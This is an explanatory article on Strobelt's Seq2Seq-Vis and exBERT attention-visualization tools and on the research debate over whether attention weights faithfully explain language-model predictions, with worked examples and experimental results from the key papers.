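# Hendrik Strobelt's attention visualization tools and the "attention is not explanation" debate

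## What do Seq2Seq-Vis and exBERT show, and what do their authors infer from it?

Seq2Seq-Vis and exBERT are interactive programs for inspecting language models, the neural networks that translate, complete or classify text. Both draw attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how much of the vector at one position in a text the model mixes into the vector at another. A user who sees a thick line from an output word to an input word may conclude that the input word produced the output. Researchers have disputed that inference since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation and how one tests it.

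Hendrik Strobelt, a computer scientist who specializes in visualization, works at IBM Research and is Explainability Lead at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, according to Möbius's *Found his calling* (2026). He built Seq2Seq-Vis (2018) with Sebastian Gehrmann, Michael Behrisch, Adam Perer, Hanspeter Pfister and Alexander Rush, and exBERT (2019–2020) with Benjamin Hoover and Gehrmann.

### How attention works

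A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector (a list of numbers). It then recalculates the vectors in stages, using information from the rest of the text. A token's vector at a given stage is called a hidden state. After a few stages, the hidden state for "bank" depends on whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced attention to machine translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Translation networks of the time were sequence-to-sequence models, which encoded an input sequence and then produced an output sequence from the result. Many of them packed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length. To avoid this bottleneck, Bahdanau and colleagues let the network draw on the vectors of all the source words each time it produced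 a target word, in proportions that it learned in training. They reported that the resulting matches between source and target words agreed well with intuition.

The calculation has three steps. Let $x'_s$ be the hidden state of source word $s$, and $y'_t$ the hidden state that stands for the translation up to word $t$. The model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a score for how well they match. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights: it raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Finally the model adds up the source vectors, each multiplied by its weight, into a context vector $c_t$:

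$$a_{s,t} = \frac{\exp(x'_s \cdot y'_t)}{\sum_k \exp(x'_k \cdot y'_t)}, \qquad c_t = \sum_s a_{s,t}\, x'_s$$

If three source words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the context vector comes from the best match.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent networks on which most earlier translation models relied and made attention the only channel between positions. Their design, the transformer, also applies attention within a single sequence, which is called self-attention. The model multiplies each word's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores the query of the word it is updating against the keys of all the words, and uses the resulting weights to mix the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

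$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax becomes hard to train. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, with separate matrices and therefore separate weights. These are the attention heads. The layer joins their outputs end to end and multiplies them by one more matrix. BERT, a transformer pre-trained on 3.3 billion tokens of English, has 12 heads in each of 12 layers in its base version, so a single sentence yields 144 sets of weights.

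In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) explain that an attention weight is literally how much a particular word counts when the model computes the next representation of the current word. Later layers transform that representation further, so the weight describes one step in computing the output.

Whether a picture of such steps explains the output depends on the standard one applies. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better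 decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending. They also hold that people cannot check faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the same two terms, adds usefulness to the user as another standard, and still lists attention weights among the ways to score input words.

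### Seq2Seq-Vis

In VentureBeat's *IBM, Harvard develop tool to tackle black box problem in AI translation*, Strobelt explained the motive for Seq2Seq-Vis by comparing older translation software to a phone book. When a rule-based system made a mistake, a developer could look up the rule responsible and fix it. Neural networks have no such rules to look up, so Seq2Seq-Vis was meant to give developers another way to trace mistakes. It is intended for people who design and train models, and who are expected to know a model's parts.

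In *Seq2Seq-Vis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) divide translation into five stages. An encoder turns the source words into hidden states, and a decoder does the same for the target words produced so far. Attention matches the two sets of states. The prediction stage combines the decoder's state with the context vector and assigns a probability to every word of the target language. The last stage is beam search. Picking the most likely word at every step can leave the program with no good way to continue, so it keeps a fixed number K of partial translations, extends each by every possible next word, and retains the K most likely results. When all of them have ended, it outputs the one with the highest total score.

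The upper half of the screen shows each stage separately. Source words appear in blue above the target words in yellow, and the width of the lines between them shows the attention weight. To reduce clutter, the tool leaves out the lines in the lowest quarter of the attention distribution at each step. Below the target words, it lists the most likely candidates for each position, with bars for their probabilities. Below those, a tree shows the partial translations that beam search kept.

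Hidden states are harder to draw, because a reader can't interpret a list of several hundred numbers. The lower half of the screen therefore uses corpus search, which lets the user guess what a vector encodes by looking at the stored words with the closest vectors. Strobelt and colleagues ran 50,000 training sentences through the model and saved the hidden states. For any state in a new translation, the tool finds the twenty nearest saved states and lists the sentences they came from, with the matching word in red. The user can shift the red mark one word to the right to see what came next in those sentences. A two-dimensional map shows how the states change over the course of the sentence.

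The tool also lets users replace a source word, pick a different target word, or overwrite the attention weights at one position, and then run the model again.

### The lost "dunkel"

The main case in the Seq2Seq-Vis paper concerns a German-to-English model that the authors trained on a small dataset. The input is the closing line of a book by the German author Jörg Fauser: "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird." A correct translation would be "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets," but the model produced "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets." The output leaves out "dunkel" (dark), and an imagined analyst goes through the five stages to find where the word was lost.

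She checks the encoder first. If it had misread "dunkel", the hidden state at that position should resemble those of unrelated words. Most of that state's twenty neighbours are forms of "dunkel" in similar uses, with a few oddities such as "db", so she concludes that the encoder works well.

The analyst next checks the decoder states at "gets" and "streets", which lie close together and share neighbours. Moving the red mark one word forward shows that the training sentences continue with "dark", "darker" or "darkness". Both states therefore seem suited to predicting the missing word, so the analyst considers a decoder error unlikely.

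The suspected attention error is that the model drew on the wrong source word when it should have predicted "dark". At the step after "gets", the display shows a very thick line to "dunkel". The analyst infers from this that attention is well set for predicting "dark", and the authors write that she can reject an attention error "with high probability". *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Seq2Seq-Vis*, a short companion paper by Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), calls this step of looking at the line a "graphical test".

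The analyst does find a problem at the prediction stage, where the model gave "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark". The authors expect beam search to correct this kind of near tie, because the sentence as a whole should be more probable with "dark". But "dark" does not appear in the search's tree of partial translations. A word can rank second at its own position and still be dropped, because it competes for the K places in the beam with the continuations of every other partial translation. The authors conclude that this was a search error, in which the beam was too narrow and cut off the better sentence.

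One part of this diagnosis rests on an experiment. The analyst clicks on "dark" in the list of candidates, which forces the model to use that word and continue from there, and the model then produces the correct translation. Evidently it could finish the sentence properly once it had the right word. The judgments about the encoder and decoder rest on resemblance to training sentences, and the judgment about attention rests on the width of a line. In this case, the analyst never uses the control for overwriting attention to test whether the weight on "dunkel" affects the probability of "dark".

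The authors also did not run the model with a wider beam. They write that a larger K would "probably" have brought "dark" into consideration, which is reasonable, but the correct sentence might still have lost. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes search errors, where the decoder misses the translation that the model scores highest, from model errors, where the model scores a worse translation higher. The loss of "dark" is a search error only if the model scores the complete correct sentence higher than the mistranslation. Forcing the word cannot show this, because it excludes every candidate without "dark".

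Later work on larger models gives some reason to doubt that a wider beam is a good general remedy. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised an exact search and applied it to a transformer that translates English into German. Ordinary beam search missed the model's top-scoring output for most sentences, even when it kept 100 partial translations at each step. But for more than half of the sentences, that top-scoring output was an empty translation. In the survey's own example, also an English–German transformer, translation quality peaked at a beam of 10 and then fell as the outputs became too short. These models differ from the one in the case study, and a slightly wider beam might well have corrected this particular sentence. In any case, the near tie between "to" and "dark" came from the model, and it fits one of the error types listed in the companion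 paper, a wrong probability distribution over words.

### exBERT

By 2019 transformers were displacing the recurrent networks for which researchers had built many of the earlier tools. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2020) brought the combination of attention display and corpus search to transformers in *exBERT*, partly because they considered attention alone an unreliable guide. The tool accepts many common transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, which predicts the next word of a text.

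exBERT's attention view shows the input sentence twice, in two columns. Curves connect each word on the left to the words on the right whose values the model mixes into it. The user chooses a layer and one or more heads, and the curves show their combined weights. Hovering over a word isolates its curves and shows the model's predictions at that position. In a model such as BERT, the user can also mask a word, which hides its identity from the model, and see how the attention changes.

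exBERT has a switch that hides special tokens, the markers such as [CLS] and [SEP] that BERT adds at the beginning and end of a text, because they can dominate the attention display. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that [SEP] received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. If attention were spread evenly, each occurrence would have received roughly 1/128. They suspect that a head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply, for example when a head that links objects to verbs processes a word that is not a noun. In support of this, they found that from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to [SEP] hardly affected BERT's output.

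When the user hides the special tokens, exBERT rescales the remaining weights, which makes faint patterns easier to see but also makes them look stronger. For example, if a word gives 0.90 of its attention to special tokens, 0.06 to one neighbour and 0.04 to another, the neighbours' weights become 0.6 and 0.4.

The corpus view searches for similar vectors, as Seq2Seq-Vis does, and adds grammatical labels. The authors run a reference text (*The Wizard of Oz* in several examples) through the model, save the vectors at every layer, and label each word with its part of speech and grammatical role. When the user selects a word, the tool lists the 50 words in the reference text with the most similar vectors. Bar charts show how many of those matches have each label, and do the same for the words that the matches attend to most. If 45 of the 50 matches were verbs, the selected vector would presumably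 encode something about being a verb.

The user can also search by head. The tool scales the outputs of all the heads in a layer to the same length, concatenates them, and sets the outputs of unselected heads to zero. The matches are words for which the selected heads produced similar outputs. Because a head's output is a sum of values weighted by attention, the search reflects those values, which the attention weights alone don't show.

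In one sentence shown in exBERT's attention view, head 7-5 of BERT (layer 7, head 5) links prepositions to their objects. This could be a coincidence, so Hoover and colleagues searched part of Wikipedia for words that resemble "in" as this head processes it, and found many other sentences with the same pattern. They present this as a quick replication of Clark and colleagues, who had tested such links on a larger scale. Clark and colleagues used hand-parsed newspaper text and, for every word, treated the other word a head attended to most as the head's prediction of a grammatical partner. For prepositions and their objects, the best head (9-6 in their numbering) was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the best fixed rule, which always picked the word two places away.

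In another example, the authors mask "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and search for similar vectors at each layer. In the early layers, the matches are mostly punctuation and words like "the". At layer 6 the vector still has no particular likeness to verbs, but by layer 9 it clearly does. A search by heads finds verbs considerably earlier. In the 2019 preprint of *exBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) placed the shift to verbs at layer 6 for the same sentence. The progression appears in both versions, but the exact layer is not reliable. The authors say that a few neighbours of a single word do not necessarily show how a head behaves in general. They offer exBERT as a way to form hypotheses that can then be checked with statistical tests.

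### Two uses of attention

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish two reasons researchers look at attention weights. Some want to know what the attention component does inside the model, which Bastings and Filippova consider a perfectly good research goal. Others want to know which input words mattered most for an output. For that purpose, Bastings and Filippova recommend feature-importance measures, which score a word by gradients (how the output responds to small changes in the word's vector) or by removing the word and rerunning the model. These measures typically cover the whole path from the input words to the output. An attention weight covers only one point on that path, and it applies to a hidden state that may already contain information from other words.

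The attention step in the "dunkel" case is mostly a study of one component. The analyst wants to know whether the model drew on the position of "dunkel" when it should have produced "dark", and the attention weight shows this directly. Her earlier check of the encoder helps, because it suggests that the vector at that position still represented "dunkel" and not mainly the words around it. The same picture would mislead anyone who took it as an explanation of the output, because the model produced "to" at that step and the thick line to "dunkel" doesn't explain why.

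*Seq2Seq-Vis* also draws a causal conclusion from attention. In one example, a small model converts written dates into numbers, and the paper compares an input with "March" to one with "May". Attention falls on "r" and "c" in "March" and on "y" in "May", and the paper concludes that the model uses these letters to tell the months apart. This is probably correct, but most of the support comes from comparing the two inputs. They are otherwise identical, so the letters that differ must cause the difference in output.

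In an exBERT example, GPT-2 is given "The man visited the nurse and told" and predicts "her" as the next word with 90% probability. When "doctor" replaces "nurse", it predicts "him" with 68% probability. Hoover and colleagues report that the attention patterns in the last three layers look the same for both sentences. The evidence that "nurse" caused the prediction of "her" came from replacing the word and rerunning the model.

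## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

In the nurse and doctor sentences, the prediction changed while the attention patterns in the last layers looked the same. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the reverse case by changing the attention weights of trained models and checking whether the predictions changed. They concluded that for the most part the weights are not a faithful account of how the model reached its prediction.

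### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Jain and Wallace's main model is a small text classifier. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, produces a hidden state for each word. One attention layer combines these states into a single vector, and an output layer turns that vector into a prediction. They trained such models to separate positive from negative film reviews (SST and IMDb), baseball from hockey posts (20 Newsgroups), and world from business news (AG News). They trained others to spot tweets about drug side effects and to identify diabetes or the type of anemia from hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models for question answering and for natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For comparison, they trained an "averaging" model that processes every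 word separately, so each hidden state contains information about only one word.

"Attention is not Explanation" argues that attention weights should have two properties if they are faithful explanations. They should correlate with measures of feature importance, such as gradients or the effect of removing a word. And replacing the model's weights with different ones, called counterfactual attention weights, should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, a heat map of the counterfactual weights would explain it as well as a heat map of the real ones.

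Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention and by importance, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic is 1 if every pair of words comes in the same order in both rankings, and 0 if half the pairs do. In the LSTM model, the average correlation with gradients was about 0.4 on SST (about 70% of pairs in the same order) and about 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups (55%). In the averaging model, it was about 0.69 and 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the difference because it mixes information from the whole text into each hidden state, while a heat map shows each weight as if it belonged to a single word.

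"Attention is not Explanation" notes that irrelevant words can lower Kendall's tau, because a long text contains many of them and their order is more or less random. But the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and word removal. On every dataset except the one for natural language inference, those two measures agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention.

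In their counterfactual tests, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one test, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For a film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model put much of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a positive score of only 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed that score by 0.006. In many texts across the datasets, shuffling made little difference even when a few words had very large weights.

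In the other test, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the output nearly unchanged. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that have no words in common. In simplified form, the search for new weights $\tilde\alpha$ in place of the originals $\hat\alpha$ is

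$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\hat\alpha)| \le \epsilon$$

where $\hat y$ is the output and $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts the search got close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, it found weights that favoured "was" over "waste" and left the score at 0.01.

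The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output substantially, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the summary are near-certain signs of diabetes, so the prediction changes a lot if the model stops attending to them. For patients without diabetes there are no such words, and very different weights gave the same output.

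Jain and Wallace concede several limits to "Attention is not Explanation". Gradients and word removal, the measures they compare attention with, are not ground truth either, and how strongly attention should correlate with them is subjective. The attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the counterfactual weights. A text may also contain more than one sufficient reason for a prediction, so different weights could highlight different good reasons. The paper tests only a few kinds of attention and leaves translation and other sequence-to-sequence tasks for later.

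### How different weights can give the same prediction

The arithmetic of these models makes the result less mysterious. The output layer computes a score from the weighted sum of hidden states, and this equals the weighted average of the scores that the hidden states would get individually. If $s_t$ is the score of word $t$ and $\alpha_t$ its attention weight, the predicted probability is

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

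Suppose a review has three words with scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 2.00 and the probability of a positive review is 0.881. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the average is 1.93 and the probability is 0.873. A heat map would highlight the first word in one case and the last word in the other, and the JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.31. But the probabilities differ by less than 0.01, so the search would accept the second set as a counterfactual. If the scores were 2.0, 0 and −2.0 instead, the same change of weights would lower the probability from 0.80 to 0.20.

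So the attention weights matter only as far as the hidden states differ in what they contribute. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that the hidden states of an LSTM are often similar. They measured how closely the direction of each hidden state matches that of the average state in the text, where 1 is an exact match. The mean was 0.68 on SST and 0.69 on IMDb, compared with 0.25 and 0.08 for vectors in random directions. When they penalized this similarity during training, it fell to 0.08 on IMDb and accuracy dropped by only about one percentage point. Shuffling the weights then did change the predictions, as it should if the weights are meaningful. Similarity can't fully explain when the weights matter, though, because it was also high (0.61) on the diabetes task, where some predictions depended heavily on them.

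The limit of 0.01 is also looser than it looks, because when a model is confident, its score can change a great deal while the probability barely moves. For example, a rise in the score from 5 to 8 takes the probability from 0.993 to just under 1.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter published a first version of their objections as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper to address some of them. In their full reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that people may misuse attention weights but argue that the counterfactual experiments don't show that the weights are useless as explanations.

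One objection is that attention can't be separated from the rest of the model, because the attention layer was trained together with the rest of the network and each part depends on the others. Jain and Wallace broke this connection by replacing the model's attention weights with ones found by a separate search for each text, and they never showed that a trained model would produce such weights. The other objection is that finding another explanation for a prediction doesn't make the one from the model false. A yes-or-no classifier reduces an average IMDb review of 179 words to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same number.

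Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests, which they ran on the yes-or-no tasks with the same kind of LSTM. They first checked whether the models need attention at all by fixing the weights so that every word counts equally. On AG News, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that is 1 for a perfect classifier) was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. On 20 Newsgroups, the scores were 0.934 and 0.942. Learned weights helped more on diabetes, where they raised the score from 0.706 to 0.775. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it," they write, and they dropped the two news datasets from their other tests. This also casts doubt on some of the correlation results, since 20 Newsgroups is where Jain and Wallace found almost no correlation. But people may well look at heat maps from such models without knowing that the weights hardly matter.

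Next they trained the same model eight times with different random starting values, to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights varied surprisingly little on SST but a lot for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less remarkable than they seem.

The third test used the LSTM's attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores with weights from different sources, including an "adversarial" LSTM trained to attend to different words from the original.

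| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with those it learned itself, and, except on the anemia dataset, much better than with the adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary and partly reflect each word's importance.

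The adversarial LSTM comes from the fourth test, which they designed to meet their own objection to weights written in by hand. They trained a complete new model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the ordinary model $b$ while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. One attention layer now has to work for all texts, which is harder than finding new weights for one text at a time.

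Models can be trained to make similar predictions with different attention weights. On IMDb, an adversarial model whose weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.405 from the original's had an F1 score of 0.906, and its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. A model trained only to imitate the predictions, with no reward for different weights, still differed by 0.011. On diabetes, performance suffered more, with the F1 score falling to 0.690 when the JSD reached 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights can be manipulated, but that searching for alternative weights separately for each text makes this look much easier than it is.

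The IMDb results support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. The adversarial model's weights gave the simple model an F1 score of only 0.700, but the adversarial model itself scored 0.905, about as well as the ordinary LSTM. Presumably it had moved information from the useful words into the positions it attended to. The ordinary weights worked well in the simple model, which is good evidence that they tend to fall on informative words. It is weaker evidence that the LSTM's predictions depended on those weights, because an LSTM can evidently predict well without them.

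Wiegreffe and Pinter call the correlation experiments convincing and do not challenge them. They also confirm that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and say this should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. In their view, the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Neither paper refutes the use of attention for plausible explanations, since doing so would require tests with people. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), which summarizes their work, cautions against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and recommends testing each model and task separately.

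Later work questioned the part they had accepted. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared attention with several newer measures of feature importance. In an LSTM, these measures had an average correlation of 0.43 with each other and 0.18 with attention. In a small transformer, their correlation with each other was only 0.11. If agreement were the test of a good explanation, at most one of them could be nearly right about the transformer, and nobody knows which. Neely and colleagues therefore advise against judging explanations by correlation. In the LSTM, attention still agrees less with the other measures than they do with each other, as Jain and Wallace had found, but this alone doesn't show that attention is wrong.

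### Removing the most attended items

Working independently of Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They tested whether the weights identify the important hidden states entering the attention layer, not whether they identify the important words of the text. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights so that they again summed to 1. They then checked whether the model still chose the same category.

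In Serrano and Smith's main models, the last attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one, which supports using attention as an explanation. But on the four datasets, between 84% and 90% of the decisions stayed the same after either removal. They think this is partly because the evidence is spread over the text. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

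They therefore kept removing items, starting from the highest weight, until the decision changed. If the weights rank items correctly, this should take few removals. For comparison, they also removed items in order of the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. In every model with an encoder (the part that mixes context into the hidden states), the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In some models, the decision changed only after a large share of hundreds of words had been removed, so removing just the few words that stand out in a heat map was not enough to change it.

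In models without an encoder, removing far fewer items was enough to change the decision, and attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. Models whose encoders looked only at neighbouring words fell in between. These results fit the high correlations in Jain and Wallace's averaging model, and they indicate that much of the problem comes from the encoder mixing information between words before attention is applied.

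### What remains in dispute

The question was still open in 2026, when *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* described it as contested. A definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) helps to show why. Under this definition, an explanation is faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation's scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, for example by removing a word. If $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change in output and $\Delta$ the actual change, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta|$ must stay within a chosen tolerance. Validity means that training prepared the model for the states that the intervention creates. If a model was never trained on text with blanks, its reaction to a blank may be weak evidence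 about the word that was there.

Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, found that large attention weights often had only small effects on the prediction. One objection to their tests is that attention is not a separable part of the model. The LSTM never learned to combine a text's hidden states with weights that its own attention layer would not have chosen, so the tests may not be valid. Bastings and Filippova report a stricter version from Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that attention can't be a causal explanation at all because nobody can intervene on it while keeping everything else in the network the same.

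Exclusivity matters less under this definition, which doesn't require an explanation to be the only one. Counterfactual weights are evidence against attention as an explanation only if one expected them to change the output. But an attention weight by itself doesn't predict any particular change. In the three-word example, a weight of 0.8 could go with a large effect or a tiny one, depending on the words' scores. A test of agreement therefore requires first deciding what the weight should predict, and the two sides never settled this.

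A valid test is hard to design without changing the model being tested. The adversarial LSTMs produce their weights in the normal way, but they are different models, so they show what an LSTM could have done, not what the original did. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) faced the same trade-off in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They used Jain and Wallace's models and datasets, masked the 10% of words with the most attention, retrained the model on the masked texts, and repeated this until every word was masked. If attention finds the important words, performance should fall faster than with random masking. On their scale, 0% means no better than random and 100% means that performance collapses at once. Attention scored 66.5% on diabetes, 29.8% on IMDb, 15.7% on SST and 7.6% on anemia. It was among the best measures on every dataset except SST, a much better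 result than earlier tests had suggested. But because the model is retrained, the scores describe a type of model on a task and don't show whether one particular model's heat map is faithful.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, left the models unchanged and varied the intervention. They kept the 20% of words with the highest attention, either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts, and compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. For Llama-3.2 on an inference task, the high-attention words preserved the prediction better than a random selection 86.4% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6% of the time when they were replaced. Changing the intervention reversed the result in 5 of 28 comparisons. For Qwen on the same task, both methods gave about 77%. This agreement is stronger evidence for attention than either figure alone,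 although both interventions produce texts unlike those the model was trained on.

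## Do the findings hold for translation models and transformers?

Seq2Seq-Vis displays translation models and exBERT displays transformers, but the experiments in the 2019 dispute used small recurrent networks that classify texts or answer questions. Jain and Wallace left translation for later, partly because they believed interpretability mattered more in classification. But Strobelt and colleagues had published Seq2Seq-Vis, a tool for interpreting translation models, the year before. Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter tested BERT or GPT-2.

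The results might well differ for translation. A yes-or-no classifier computes its attention weights once, while a translation model computes new weights for every word it produces and picks each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so the wrong weights have more chances to change the output. But the decoder also uses the words it has already produced, and can sometimes continue from those while relying little on the source sentence.

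### Changing the weights in a translation model

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested counterfactual attention weights on an LSTM that translates German into English. In one sentence, the model attended mostly to "verfügbar" when it produced "accessible". When they took all the attention away from "verfügbar" and gave most of it to "alle" (all), the model still produced "accessible".

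They then ran the test on a whole test set. They changed the weights for one output word at a time, left the rest of the translation alone, and counted how often the model still chose the same word. They counted function words, such as "the" and "is", separately from content words.

| Change to the weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 33% | 6% |
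| Made equal | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the above | 68% | 21% |
| All set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the largest kept | 71% | 83% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention can't reliably explain what a translation model does, but their figures for content words look more favorable to attention. Of these words, 79% survived none of the three counterfactuals, and 83% survived when only the most attended position was kept. The 21% that survived at least one counterfactual is a lower bound, though, because a search like Jain and Wallace's would probably find more counterfactuals that preserve the word. The content words that survived most often included "bit" (88%) and "course" (87%), presumably because phrases like "a little bit" and "of course" are easy to complete.

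Function words depend more on the words already produced. At least one of the counterfactuals preserved "to" in 86% of cases and the end-of-translation marker in 94%. In the "dunkel" sentence, a different model produced "to" while attending to the German word for "dark". There too, "to" may have come mainly from the preceding English words, an influence that the lines to the source sentence don't show. Moradi and colleagues also warn against using attention to explain why a translation ended too early.

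In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) proposed a reason for the difference between tasks. When a model classifies single texts, its attention layer scores each hidden state against one learned vector, which is the same for every text. They argue that the weight then acts only as a gate, controlling how much of each word gets through. In translation, the score also depends on the decoder's current state, and in natural language inference it depends on the second sentence.

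Shuffling the attention weights of trained models reduced accuracy on single-text tasks by about 4 percentage points on average. On the inference dataset SNLI, accuracy fell by 41 points, from 75.7%. For translations of image captions, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 31.3 to 1.6. Models trained with equal attention weights from the start did better, but still lost 10.4 BLEU points in translation, compared with about half a percentage point of accuracy on single texts.

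These experiments show that the models need attention, but not that each weight measures a word's importance. In the SNLI model, the second sentence can influence the prediction only through the attention weights. Making them equal hides that sentence completely, and accuracy drops to about 34%, which is chance for three categories. Jain and Wallace had also tested tasks with two texts, and the correlation between attention and gradients was no higher there, at about 0.4 on SNLI and 0.2 on questions about CNN news articles. The gate argument also proves less than Vashishth and colleagues claim, because a reader could still learn something about the prediction from a gate that lets "waste" through and blocks "the".

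Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, annotators judged them relevant for 84% of IMDb film reviews and 98.5% of examples from bAbI, a question-answering dataset. With shuffled weights, the film-review model still classified 84% of reviews correctly (down from 91%), but the bAbI model answered only 24% of questions correctly (down from 98%). So the words with the most attention looked relevant in both tasks, but the film-review model hardly depended on the attention weights.

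### Attention and word alignment

Translation offers another check on attention, because people can mark which source word each output word translates. Bahdanau and colleagues had found that attention matched their intuitions about these word pairs. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention with the output of a standard alignment program and showed a German–English case in which the two disagreed. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* cites a 2017 finding that, for verbs, attention captures information besides the equivalent word.

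Transformers made the comparison harder, since they have several layers of attention to the source sentence. *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li et al., 2019) added up the weights of all the heads in each layer and took the source word with the highest total as the match for each translated word. It scored the matches by alignment error rate, which is 0 if they agree perfectly with human annotations. In a six-layer German-to-English model, the error rates from the first layer to the last were 88, 72, 57, 54, 82 and 94. Counting which words occur together in the training data gave 53, slightly better than the best layer. For Chinese to English, the best layer (45) beat the counts (66).

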